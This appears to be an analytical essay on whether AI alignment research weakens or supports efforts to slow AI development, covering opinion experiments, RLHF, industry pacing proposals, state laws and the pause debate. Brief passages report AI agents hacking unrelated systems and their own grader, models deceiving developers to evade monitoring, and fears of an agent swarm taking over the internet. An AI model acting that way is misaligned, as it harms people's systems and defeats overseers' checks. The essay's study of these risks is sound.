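The closest result on reassurance concerns energy use. In an experiment with 2,142 Americans, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*) found that messages presenting AI as good for the environment lowered support for regulating it and raised support for subsidies. Good news about a technology can weaken support for limits on it. But news of a safeguard against catastrophe is different from news of an environmental benefit, because it also reminds people that there is a catastrophe to avoid.

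Another experiment, in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), varied the safeguards on a single project. Respondents imagined working at a technology company and believing that its most advanced AI model had subjective experience. Among AI researchers, 54% of the control group supported the project, compared with 22% of those who read that it had no safeguards. The lack of safeguards reduced support, but the question concerned one unusual project, not limits on the whole industry.

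*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) found that Americans who read about deceptive uses of AI in elections were more likely to support a complete stop to AI development and use. Among those who had not read about them, 39% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats supported a stop.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, while warnings about human extinction had the least. If most supporters of AI limits are worried about jobs or children, progress in alignment might not reassure them much, because it would not address those worries.

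*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in which people in seven countries chose between sets of AI rules with randomly varied features. On average they preferred safety to innovation, government authority to private authority, and international rules to national ones. People who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive of regulation. This correlation is consistent with the reassurance effect, but it does not show that lowering someone's sense of risk would lower their support. In message testing by the consultancy Engagious (2026), some conservative men feared that American rules would leave China unconstrained, though most of them supported a binding international agreement.

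Polls can be mistaken for evidence of displacement. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely American voters in June. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose a temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's, but only 21% chose it over mandatory safety standards. Support for a ban on local data centres similarly fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative came with guardrails.

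These voters had to choose one option, so the poll could not record support for both standards and a ban. The guardrails for data centres also included job protections. Most importantly, the voters compared policies without being told that researchers were making AI safer, and a person can prefer strict standards to a ban without being less afraid of AI.

The same poll found that 82% agreed companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. Someone who holds this view should drop the objection if alignment succeeds. Whether dropping it counts as displacement depends on how good the proof of control is, so an experiment would have to test whether people can tell strong evidence from weak.

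For example, researchers could divide participants into three groups. One would read about the AI agents that reduced ten known alignment failures, another would read the same account and also learn that many dangerous failures have no reliable test, and a third would read about something else. All three would then say whether they supported a pause. If support fell only in the first group, the cause would be how people report safety research, not the research itself. Detecting a fall from 60% to 55% with reasonable reliability would take about 1,500 people in each group.

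### Officials, activists and companies

Even a good experiment on the public would miss other ways a technical fix could displace limits. Without any voter changing their mind, a company could cite its safety research when it lobbies against a law, or a foundation could pay for alignment work instead of a campaign for a treaty. Wagner thinks that in climate policy, public opinion "matters a lot less than what vested interests want".

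One study, *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018), ran experiments with environmental activists and government officials as well as voters. The researchers asked, for example, whether the government should ban the sale of bluefin tuna, and whether it should still do so if fishing companies voluntarily stayed out of 20% or 40% of the waters where the fish live. Other issues included car fuel efficiency, insecticides and plastic packaging. Fairly modest voluntary measures made all three groups less likely to want strict regulation.

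The activists' response is striking because they had shown that they cared. One sample was 2,374 people with ties to the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, and another was people who had signed a climate petition. Some of the drop in support for a ban could still be reasonable, because fishing in fewer places may protect some tuna and so partly substitute for one.

Malhotra and colleagues found the strongest effects when every company in an industry took part. If AI is similar, a voluntary safety accord among all the leading developers would weaken demand for a law more than one company's safety policy would. Advocates of restraint would then have more reason to worry about corporate promises than about news of alignment research, though no experiment has compared the two.

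Officials may also act on what they expect the public to do. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo describe a climate disaster game, run by Andrews, Delton and Kline (2022), in which some people played citizens and others policymakers. The citizens did not relax their efforts when geoengineering was available, but the policymakers partly expected them to. A government that made the same mistake might withhold a useful remedy to prevent a reaction that would not have happened.

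## What alignment work has done in the AI industry since 2022

The AI industry's record gives some evidence about what companies, investors and lawmakers do with alignment research. An alignment method helped make chatbots popular in 2022, the best-known example of the acceleration effect. In 2026, many alignment researchers and several of the executives who employ them called for slower development.

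### Training on human feedback

A language model that has only learned to predict text is awkward to use. If a user types a question, the model may simply add more questions, since lists of questions are common on the internet. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the model to give answers that people prefer. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, led the early work on it. OpenAI's alignment team later applied it to the language model GPT-3. As Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, explain, the team hired 40 contractors and worked in three steps:

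1. Contractors wrote good answers to a range of prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. GPT-3 produced several answers to each of about 33,000 other prompts, and contractors ranked them. The team used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people would like.
3. GPT-3 wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted GPT-3 to make high-scoring answers more likely.

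The reward model turns rankings into scores. If two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that a contractor prefers the first is

1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make these predictions best fit the contractors' choices. In the third step, the team also penalised GPT-3 for moving too far from the version that imitated the contractors, because it might otherwise learn to give odd answers that the reward model overrated.

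Contractors preferred answers from a small model trained this way to those from the original GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). When both models had 175 billion parameters, contractors preferred the new one 85% of the time. On tasks where the prompt contained all the necessary facts, the new models made something up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. They also produced less toxic text, but were no less biased. They did somewhat worse on a few standard language tests until the team mixed some ordinary text prediction back into the training.

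In this case the safety gain and the commercial gain were largely the same, because a model that follows instructions and makes less up is both better aligned and a better product. A company could also now get answers that people liked more from a much smaller model, which costs less to run.

### Nielsen's argument that alignment speeds up the danger

In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). By one estimate, it had 100 million monthly users two months later, faster growth than any earlier consumer app. The scientist Michael Nielsen argues in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that RLHF played a crucial part in this success, because earlier chatbots had often offended people. ChatGPT then helped start a heavily funded race to build superintelligence.

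Nielsen thinks alignment does little about the main danger of superintelligence, which he believes is the power it gives to whoever uses it, even if nobody ever loses control of it. A system that understands biology well enough to cure diseases can also help someone design a pandemic. Developers can train it to refuse, but armed forces and other groups will want versions without such limits, and safeguards are easy to remove. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars' worth of extra training made an openly available model far more helpful to someone trying to make pandemic agents. Nielsen also thinks alignment makes AI acceptable to consumers, governments and the media, so companies earn more and reach dangerous capabilities sooner.

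Nielsen calls alignment "market-supplied safety" because companies pay for it to give customers the well-behaved products they want. Companies have much less reason to pay for other kinds of safety, such as keeping dangerous technologies from spreading, so society gets too little of them. He believes many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have raised the risk of human extinction or something about as bad, though he desperately hopes he is wrong. He would rather people built governance and defences outside the AI companies, an approach close to Bostrom's differential technological development.

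The argument depends on two independent claims. One is that well-aligned systems would not protect the world from badly aligned or malicious ones, which nobody can test yet. The other is that alignment work has sped up AI a good deal, about which there is some evidence.

### How much did human feedback speed up AI?

Christiano had already addressed the second claim in 2023, in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a post on the LessWrong forum. He argued that RLHF mattered little to AI companies' income at the time, since training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He also expected safety researchers to account for only a small part of progress, because they are a small part of the field and are not trying to speed it up. His wild guess was that his own work at OpenAI had made powerful AI arrive a few days sooner.

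He also thought holding the method back would have had downsides. People would have underestimated AI for longer and then caught up abruptly, which is a form of the overhang argument. And researchers needed a working basic method before they could study how it fails.

Readers disputed the estimate. One guessed that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI, and credited most of the chatbot's success to RLHF. According to a reply, this was an increase of 2–5% if total investment was $200–500 billion, as the first reader thought, and it might bring advanced AI forward by a week or two. The reply also included an estimate that AI would have been delayed by one to four weeks if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. The first reader answered that the new money was probably three to five times as harmful as other AI investment, because more of it would go directly into building general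 AI. All these figures are guesses, but even the higher ones are small compared with the delays of a year or more that advocates of a pause want.

Christiano's claim that imitation works nearly as well as RLHF looks doubtful. In the paper by Ouyang and colleagues, which Christiano co-authored, contractors preferred the RLHF model to one trained only by imitation 73% of the time. A participant in the LessWrong discussion also pointed to Sydney, the aggressive chatbot that Microsoft released in early 2023, as an example of how a product without RLHF would turn out, although it was a guess that Microsoft had not used RLHF.

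RLHF alone was not enough to start the boom. OpenAI published its results in March 2022, but most people took no notice until ChatGPT appeared eight months later. ChatGPT was also free, had a simple chat window and used a stronger underlying model than the original GPT-3, all of which probably helped.

Nielsen's idea of market-supplied safety is also in tension with his criticism that alignment work speeds up AI. If there is strong market demand for alignment, companies would soon have developed something like RLHF without help from people worried about extinction. Those people would have sped up AI only by the time they saved. One reader of Christiano's post concluded that his work would then have made no difference either way. The reply in the discussion was that doing something sooner still matters, which is true of both the harm and the benefit. Nielsen's criticism therefore applies best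 to commercially useful alignment work that companies would otherwise have done much later.

### Safety tests that measured capability

If alignment and usefulness overlap, a company can present an ordinary improvement as progress on safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured this overlap in *Safetywashing*. They combined the results of 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score for each of 26 chat models. They then correlated the models' ranking on capability with their ranking on safety, where 100% would mean that the two rankings were identical and 0% that they were unrelated.

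MT-Bench, in which AI models grade answers to 80 questions, had a 78.7% correlation with capability. Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, had a 62.1% correlation. Researchers used both as measures of alignment. Capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. The alignment tests therefore tracked capability about as closely as another capability test would, so a developer could raise its alignment scores just by training a bigger model.

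This finding was about the two 2024 tests, which measured what answers people like and could not show whether a model would deceive its developer. Some later research avoids the problem. In 2026, for example, AI agents reduced ten known alignment failures but had to leave the model's general ability unchanged, so they could not succeed simply by making it smarter.

Events since then have also shown that more capable models are not automatically safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He adds that similar but less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including his own. The models involved were far more capable than those of 2024, and a test of how much people like a model's answers would have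 given little warning.

### Calls for limits from inside the companies

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve too fast for anyone to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing that process. They wanted society to have the option of slowing down, because competition discourages each company and country from doing so alone, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

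The signatories included John Schulman and Jan Leike, who had both worked on the 2022 RLHF paper, and leaders of alignment work at Google and Meta. Alignment research had evidently not reassured them, but they may not be typical, since people often go into alignment because they are already worried.

In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, was in a good position to calm the public. He instead replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

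Amodei's essay appeared a few days later. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He feared that within 6–12 months a swarm like OpenAI's could take over the entire internet. The essay has a three-step plan:

1. Companies give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support.
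3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

His case for slowing down depends heavily on alignment research. He writes that a pause made little sense when people proposed one in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to show the failures that matter. Today's models, he argues, are an "almost endless gold mine of insight", so researchers could make good use of an extra year or two. This is close to Bostrom's argument for a late pause, and it treats steering and restraint as complements.

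In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) uses the same optimism to argue against a complete stop. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes companies can build AI safely, and he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. If a halt is needed, this is the closest thing to displacement in the record, because the head of a leading company cites confidence in steering as a reason to reject a halt. His two other reasons, the benefits of AI and the risk that authoritarian states would build it first, might be enough for him even if he were less confident.

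In the second essay, Amodei also answers Nielsen. He expects well-built AI systems to be among the best defences against those that people build carelessly or use maliciously. If he is right, alignment has a value that Nielsen leaves out. But Amodei concedes part of the case about acceleration. Anthropic tries to set an example for other companies to copy, which works best when it is in the lead, and he admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that this encourages rivals to copy the race as well as the safety practices, and that Anthropic's best practices are still far from adequate.

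### What the companies did and what they asked of others

In September Anthropic committed only to the first step of Amodei's plan, and it has since begun working with the evaluators. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company went further in November by delaying the main training of its next model from that month to January, and that it will extend the delay if its safety work is not ready. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. The company moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

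Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models.

| Company | Did or promised | Asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Outside evaluators; at least six weeks' delay in training; a 14-day wait, as an experiment | A law with a wait of perhaps 60–90 days at first; limits on the pace of progress; agreements with China |
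| OpenAI | Outside evaluators; no stock market listing in 2026, citing safety work | National safety requirements; common international methods for deciding when to slow or stop |
| Meta | Says it delayed its Muse model for months | No coordinated slowdown |

The gap is clearest in the waiting period, where Anthropic adopted 14 days per model, between a sixth and a quarter of what Amodei wants the law to require. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that if the point of no return is six model generations away, these waits would add only 84 days in total. Even that assumes all progress stops during each wait, but Anthropic promised only to keep the new model out of this research, so its researchers can go on using older ones.

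The six-week training delay is more substantial. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei's argument that six weeks matter when leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead. Anthropic gave up some of its lead for safety, but the delay was far shorter than the year or two that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk.

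Rivals were quicker to agree with Amodei than to act. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all endorsed the first essay within nine hours. Altman later said that progress would still be rapid, but slower than it could be, because safety cases and monitoring "have significant costs". Hassabis has proposed a standards body that would test models and probably be funded by the industry.

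Other executives opposed a coordinated slowdown or were wary of it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said that every company already has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia said that market forces made new laws unnecessary. Microsoft's Satya Nadella welcomed deliberate pacing but did not want a handful of companies to control it.

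Zuckerberg and Huang agree with Nielsen that the market pays for safety, but they think it pays for enough of it. If they are wrong, their argument could cause displacement without any change in public opinion. Meta's delay of Muse (Business Times, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months*, 2026) makes their argument a little more credible, but it does not address the signatories' worry that a company that slows down alone will fall behind.

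### Do the calls serve the companies' interests?

Critics have accused AI companies of using safety to serve their own interests. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, their proposals were probably a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour the companies they are supposed to control. On 18 September, four consumers filed an antitrust complaint against four companies, alleging that the push for pacing was an agreement to hold back product improvements. That same day, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, defended the industry's change of mind as responsible and not self-interested (Constantin, 2026, *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence*).

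Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic called for a slowdown in June 2026, days after it had reportedly filed confidentially to go public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion. Berkowitz suggests another motive: putting safety first in public may be the industry's only way to avoid a harsher crackdown.

Anthropic's training delay partly meets Sacks's challenge because it binds nobody else, but the short waiting period does not meet it. Häggström wants Anthropic to stop completely and Sacks suspects a trick, but here both object to the gap between what the company recommends and what it does. Investors do not seem to have seen the November measures as very costly. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% early on the day of the announcement, though they had been volatile since their launch that month, and one morning's price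 is weak evidence.

The proposals could be right even if self-interest motivated them. In models of races, companies can gain from a common limit that also makes everyone safer. Self-interest is less a reason to reject the proposals than to check their details, such as whether a rule would slow the leading companies or only keep new ones out.

### What the laws took from safety research

Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and the similar Illinois SB 315 take effect in January 2027. Safety research had little influence on the thresholds that decide which companies these laws cover. California uses computing power to define a frontier model. The New York rules apply to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Both are rough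 measures that officials can check without testing a model.

Safety research matters more for what the law requires of companies. California requires large developers to publish how they test for catastrophic risks and what they will do about them, but lets each company choose its own tests and danger levels. The law therefore depends on researchers to invent good tests. Developers must also report certain incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, except in experiments designed to bring out such behaviour. Alignment researchers run these experiments, and this part of the law would be hard to explain without their work.

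Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of frontier AI companies, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors will need standards for judging a company's safety work, and researchers will have to supply many of them.

These laws are mostly steering, since they do not set a safety level that every model must reach before development can continue. In this respect they are weaker than the NIH rules on recombinant DNA, which barred researchers from some experiments unless they had a suitably weakened bacterium. Amodei's proposals for a federal law would add outside evaluators and limits on speed. He wants states to be free to pass stricter rules in most areas, and opposes exempting companies from liability for harm just because they complied with the regulations.

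The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is much closer to pure restraint. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026, and Congress has not passed it. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

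Even this bill would need safety research, because officials would have to find out whether a system has a forbidden trait. If the definition is too broad, the ban covers ordinary products, which is the magazine's complaint. In November Casar made a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. Amodei's speed limit would delay that same process rather than forbid it.

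### Why the record has no clean comparison

We cannot measure how much alignment work accelerated AI because there is no similar industry without it for comparison. The leading developers all adopted human feedback or something close to it. ChatGPT's training, interface, price and underlying model also changed together, so we cannot separate their contributions to its success.

It is just as hard to tell how much alignment work contributed to the calls for limits. By September 2026 AI was improving faster, agents had broken into real systems, and American elections were 51 days away. Alignment researchers helped people understand the danger, but the break-ins would have alarmed people anyway. We can't learn much by comparing companies either. Anthropic has done a great deal of alignment research and made the most detailed proposals for slowing down, but its founders' fear of AI could have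 caused both.

AI companies describe their spending and staffing too vaguely to show whether alignment has taken resources away from work on policy. Amodei writes only that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying, addressing and explaining the risks, a fraction that combines research with public information. Nielsen observes that as AI companies grow, they spend more on technical alignment, so it comes to dominate the field of AI safety. That could happen even if spending on policy were also growing. In Anthropic's training delay, at least, steering and restraint did not compete for staff, because the company used the pause to put more people on security and monitoring.

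## The dispute over alignment work among people who want AI slowed

Many people who fear an AI catastrophe want development slowed, but they disagree about what alignment researchers should do in the meantime. Some think the research should go on, even at the leading companies, in case a pause never happens. Others think this work helps keep the race going, or that researchers can't finish it in time. Much of the argument is in essays and blog posts from the autumn of 2026, which contain few measurements but make clear which assumptions each side's argument depends on.

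### MIRI's proposal for a halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want a global halt. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. They doubt that humans can solve alignment at today's level of intelligence, and would leave it to enhanced humans. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith reads this as close to a call to give up technical alignment work, but notes that Yudkowsky has supported interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a model.

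Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for MIRI in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of California's threshold for a frontier model. Even DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times that much computation to train. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than 16 top AI chips of the time, together worth about $500,000, outside a monitored facility. People could keep using existing models. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would first use diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the project.

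The halt might last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it when alignment researchers have a record of success over several years, experts agree that the methods work for superintelligence, and there are strong controls on misuse. Their plan for ending the halt therefore depends partly on alignment research, even though they don't trust it to make a race safe.

They also reject the late pause that Bostrom and Amodei prefer. They argue that nobody can reliably predict when a system will become dangerous, and that once a dangerous system exists, governments would have to control how people run it as well as how companies train new ones.

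### Carlsmith's case for doing both

Carlsmith wants society to be able to stop AI development if the evidence shows it must, which he calls "building the brakes". He is most hopeful about national laws, which could require safety cases at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight. The requirement would apply again at each new level of capability, because he doesn't expect one pause to solve alignment for good.

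If alignment is hard, he expects humanity to need some restraint to survive. But he thinks never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake, and he doubts that a ban could hold forever, so alignment research has to succeed eventually. It might also save people if no pause happens. He concedes that working only for a ban makes more sense for someone who is highly confident that nothing short of a ban lasting decades can save humanity, but he sees no good basis for that confidence.

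### Alexander's fallback plan

The blogger Scott Alexander began a new round of the dispute in October 2026 with a post called *Against SURA*, which stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his definition of SURA as the view that a company that takes alignment seriously must stop even if its rivals keep racing. Its worried employees should quit, including those who work on alignment, and a worried country should restrict AI whatever other countries do.

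Alexander himself supports a global pause. He calls any strategy that works for one "Plan A". The label covers several plans from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, among them the proposal that the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040. "Plan C" is for a world without a global pause. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, summarises it in four steps:

1. Companies that take alignment seriously race to widen their lead over the others.
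2. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree on a pause among themselves.
3. They devote themselves to making one system as safe as possible.
4. They release it at the last moment before the other companies catch up.

Alexander objects to SURA because it would ruin this fallback. If careful companies stop, less careful ones take the lead.

### How likely is a global pause?

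Alexander thinks that a global pause probably won't happen, and that a large share of humanity's chances therefore depends on Plan C. Mowshowitz calls this the strongest point in Alexander's post, though he disagrees with much of the rest. Even Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for the treaty they propose does not exist.

Carlsmith replies that political will could change drastically once AI begins to transform people's lives. He repeats Yudkowsky and Soares's example of the Second World War, in which the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people and spent about $6 trillion in today's money. The example shows that governments can make an enormous effort, but the Allies made theirs to fight an enemy, whereas a pause would require rivals to restrain their own projects and trust each other to do the same.

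A low chance of a pause doesn't settle the matter, because what counts is how much each strategy changes the odds. Let *a* be the chance of a global pause, S the chance that humanity survives if there is one, and C the chance that it survives if there isn't. Suppose a SURA campaign adds *d* to the chance of a pause but takes *e* off C. The campaign improves the overall chance of survival if

d(S − C) > (1 − a − d)e

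In an example with invented numbers, *a* is 10%, *d* is 5 percentage points and S is 90%. Someone who puts C at 50% should support the campaign only if it lowers C by less than 2.4 points. Someone who puts C at 5% would lose nothing overall even if the campaign reduced C to zero. Two people can therefore agree about politics and still reach opposite conclusions about SURA because one thinks alignment is much harder than the other does.

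Mowshowitz also questions whether *e* is positive. Extreme forms of SURA could harm Plan C, but Mowshowitz expects reasonable ones to help it. For instance, public alarm might push companies to spend more on safety even if they never pause.

### Can alignment succeed in a short lead?

Plan C leaves researchers very little time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Human researchers are unlikely to finish by then, so the plan depends heavily on AI systems doing the research.

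Scher and colleagues call relying on AI systems to solve alignment an irresponsible gamble. They argue that early systems may not be able to solve alignment for superintelligence quickly, and that more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. Researchers would also need either an aligned system or a way to get useful work out of a misaligned one. In 2025, Scher and colleagues wrote that the field had made little progress. That is less true since AI agents reduced ten known alignment failures in 2026, but tests existed for all ten, and researchers still need a way to judge work that can't be tested.

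Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, also criticized the companies' plans in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, from September 2026. He said that the companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks "yet offer no convincing technical solutions". Carlsmith considers automated alignment work a better bet than the alternatives, because he finds it plausible enough that researchers can make it safe and effective. Mowshowitz is unsure, and respects people who think alignment under Plan C is almost hopeless.

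Solving alignment might still not be enough. Dai, in *Wei Dai's Shortform*, lists other problems that a few months would not solve, such as how to treat AI systems that may be conscious, how to protect people from AI-powered manipulation, and how to prevent a small group from gaining too much power. Dai thinks at least one of them probably needs a pause of several decades. This is a good argument for Plan A, which Alexander already prefers. It is a weaker argument against having a fallback, since a world with these problems is better off if its AI is aligned.

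### Would a company that stays ahead stop in time?

Under Plan C, companies would race until AI is almost superintelligent and then stop, when the reward for continuing is greatest. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argues that competition makes every frontier company invest too little in safety because the penalty for falling behind is too high. If so, a company's good intentions are weak evidence that it will stop when the plan requires. Alexander accepts that the companies might fail to agree on a pause.

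In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving proposes a test that a company could run much earlier. The company would stop its frontier training, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments too, while inviting others to join. Its staff would move to alignment and to products based on existing models. If the others didn't pause, the company would resume training.

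This answers much of Alexander's objection, because the careful company loses some time but keeps its position relative to its rivals. Alexander would rather have companies promise to pause if their rivals do. This sounds less demanding, but Irving points out that it may be harder to get, because the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' intentions, which companies rarely do. A company that pauses on its own can define pausing to suit its existing teams.

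A participant in the debate over *AI pause will likely backfire* objected that a unilateral halt isn't credible without assurances and would probably do little to stop the wider race. Outside evaluators could make a halt more credible if they had enough access to confirm that training had stopped. No one knows whether rivals would follow. Anthropic's training delay of November 2026 didn't really test this, because the company tied the delay's length to its own safety work rather than to rivals' actions.

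### Does staying make the race respectable?

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) asks researchers to consider whether they are helping to push humanity towards catastrophe. He thinks that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with the aim of making the next model easier to ship. He rejects the argument that America must build advanced AI before China, or one company before another, because he thinks none of them is ready to build it safely.

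He concedes that people who stay have far more information and resources than the public. But he admits that he played down the danger for years because he wanted to keep doing work he loved, and he suspects others may be doing the same. This is a reason to distrust arguments for staying, but it doesn't refute them.

Bengio wants researchers to continue working on AI safety outside AI companies. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build AI that is safe by design, and in October 2026 Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to its work. His letter is partly a recruiting appeal. Benton also stayed in the field, leaving Anthropic for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI companies' systems. When a researcher makes such a move, the loss to safety is only the difference between what that person could do inside a company and outside it. That loss is larger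 for someone who needs access to unreleased models than for someone who can study public ones.

Much of the moral argument uses analogies. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes at length from Alexander's reply to Buterin. Alexander writes that war is evil but that Ukraine should not surrender and good people should not desert its army. Similarly, he wants nuclear disarmament by treaty but opposes one country giving up its weapons while its enemies keep theirs.

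Pace replies with a story in which drug cartels in Mexico are arming themselves to overthrow the government. A second group arms itself to seize power first, promising to arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government, if it stops the cartels, should reward the second group or arrest its members too.

In this story a government can stop both groups, whereas in Alexander's examples nobody can stop both sides. Part of what looks like a moral disagreement is therefore about whether governments will act. The analogies also differ in who is at risk. Ukraine's army doesn't endanger all of humanity by defending the country, but a careful AI company might. Pace includes this danger in another example, where two countries race to build enough nuclear weapons to threaten a third that is already heavily armed, and firing more than 100 nuclear weapons would cause human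 extinction.

Buterin's objection depends less on the odds. He thinks people should choose methods that would make the world better if everyone used them, a principle he says he learned partly from Alexander's essays. He objects that anyone who believes they are the good side can use Plan C's reasoning to justify a race, and he thinks this reasoning is no different in practice from openly nationalist calls to win. Alexander answers that he also wants bargains that benefit both sides, but that failed bargaining doesn't mean the better side should surrender.

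### Does quitting move the public?

Mowshowitz thinks people obviously help when they leave the companies and raise the alarm. The best example is Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026. But Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that others had left AI companies with similar warnings before. The difference this time was that key people still at Anthropic publicly agreed. Their agreement strengthened Coxon's warning, and nobody inside could have confirmed it if every worried employee had already left.

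The resignation also came soon after AI agents had broken into real computer systems, so we can't tell how much of the public reaction the resignation caused. Alexander argues that SURA would reduce even the chance of a global pause. This could happen if, for example, companies without worried staff fought harder against regulation. Nobody has measured either effect.

In November 2026 MIRI launched an advertising campaign against superintelligence, with plans for a cinema film and outdoor posters. In a LessWrong post, *rcc's Shortform*, rcc (2026) complained that the film didn't define superintelligence or explain why it would kill anyone. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) thinks some people concerned about AI are too afraid of involving the public, whom they imagine as a wild god with unpredictable powers.

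Two years earlier, the pseudonymous forum user robo had accused alignment researchers of displacement. In *robo's Shortform*, robo (2024) argued that between 2013 and 2023, people who wanted to prevent dangerous AI mostly did research on how to build AI. They considered it gauche to ask governments for a ban, and they had no plan ready when the public turned out to be fairly receptive to regulation. This is one person's recollection, and the displacement it describes involved no reassurance, because the people most worried about AI simply spent their time on research instead of seeking a ban.

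### Can alignment research be separated from capability research?

A halt that allows alignment research needs a rule for distinguishing it from capability research. The MIRI treaty shows how difficult this is, because it limits research as well as computing power. Scher and colleagues say they dislike restricting research but think it necessary. If algorithms kept improving at the recent pace, a run of 10²² operations, which the treaty would not monitor, could within about four years match what a run at the 10²⁴ limit achieves today, and ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous.

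Sudden advances would be harder to handle. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, equalled about two years of ordinary progress. Researchers might also find an entirely different approach that needs far fewer chips.

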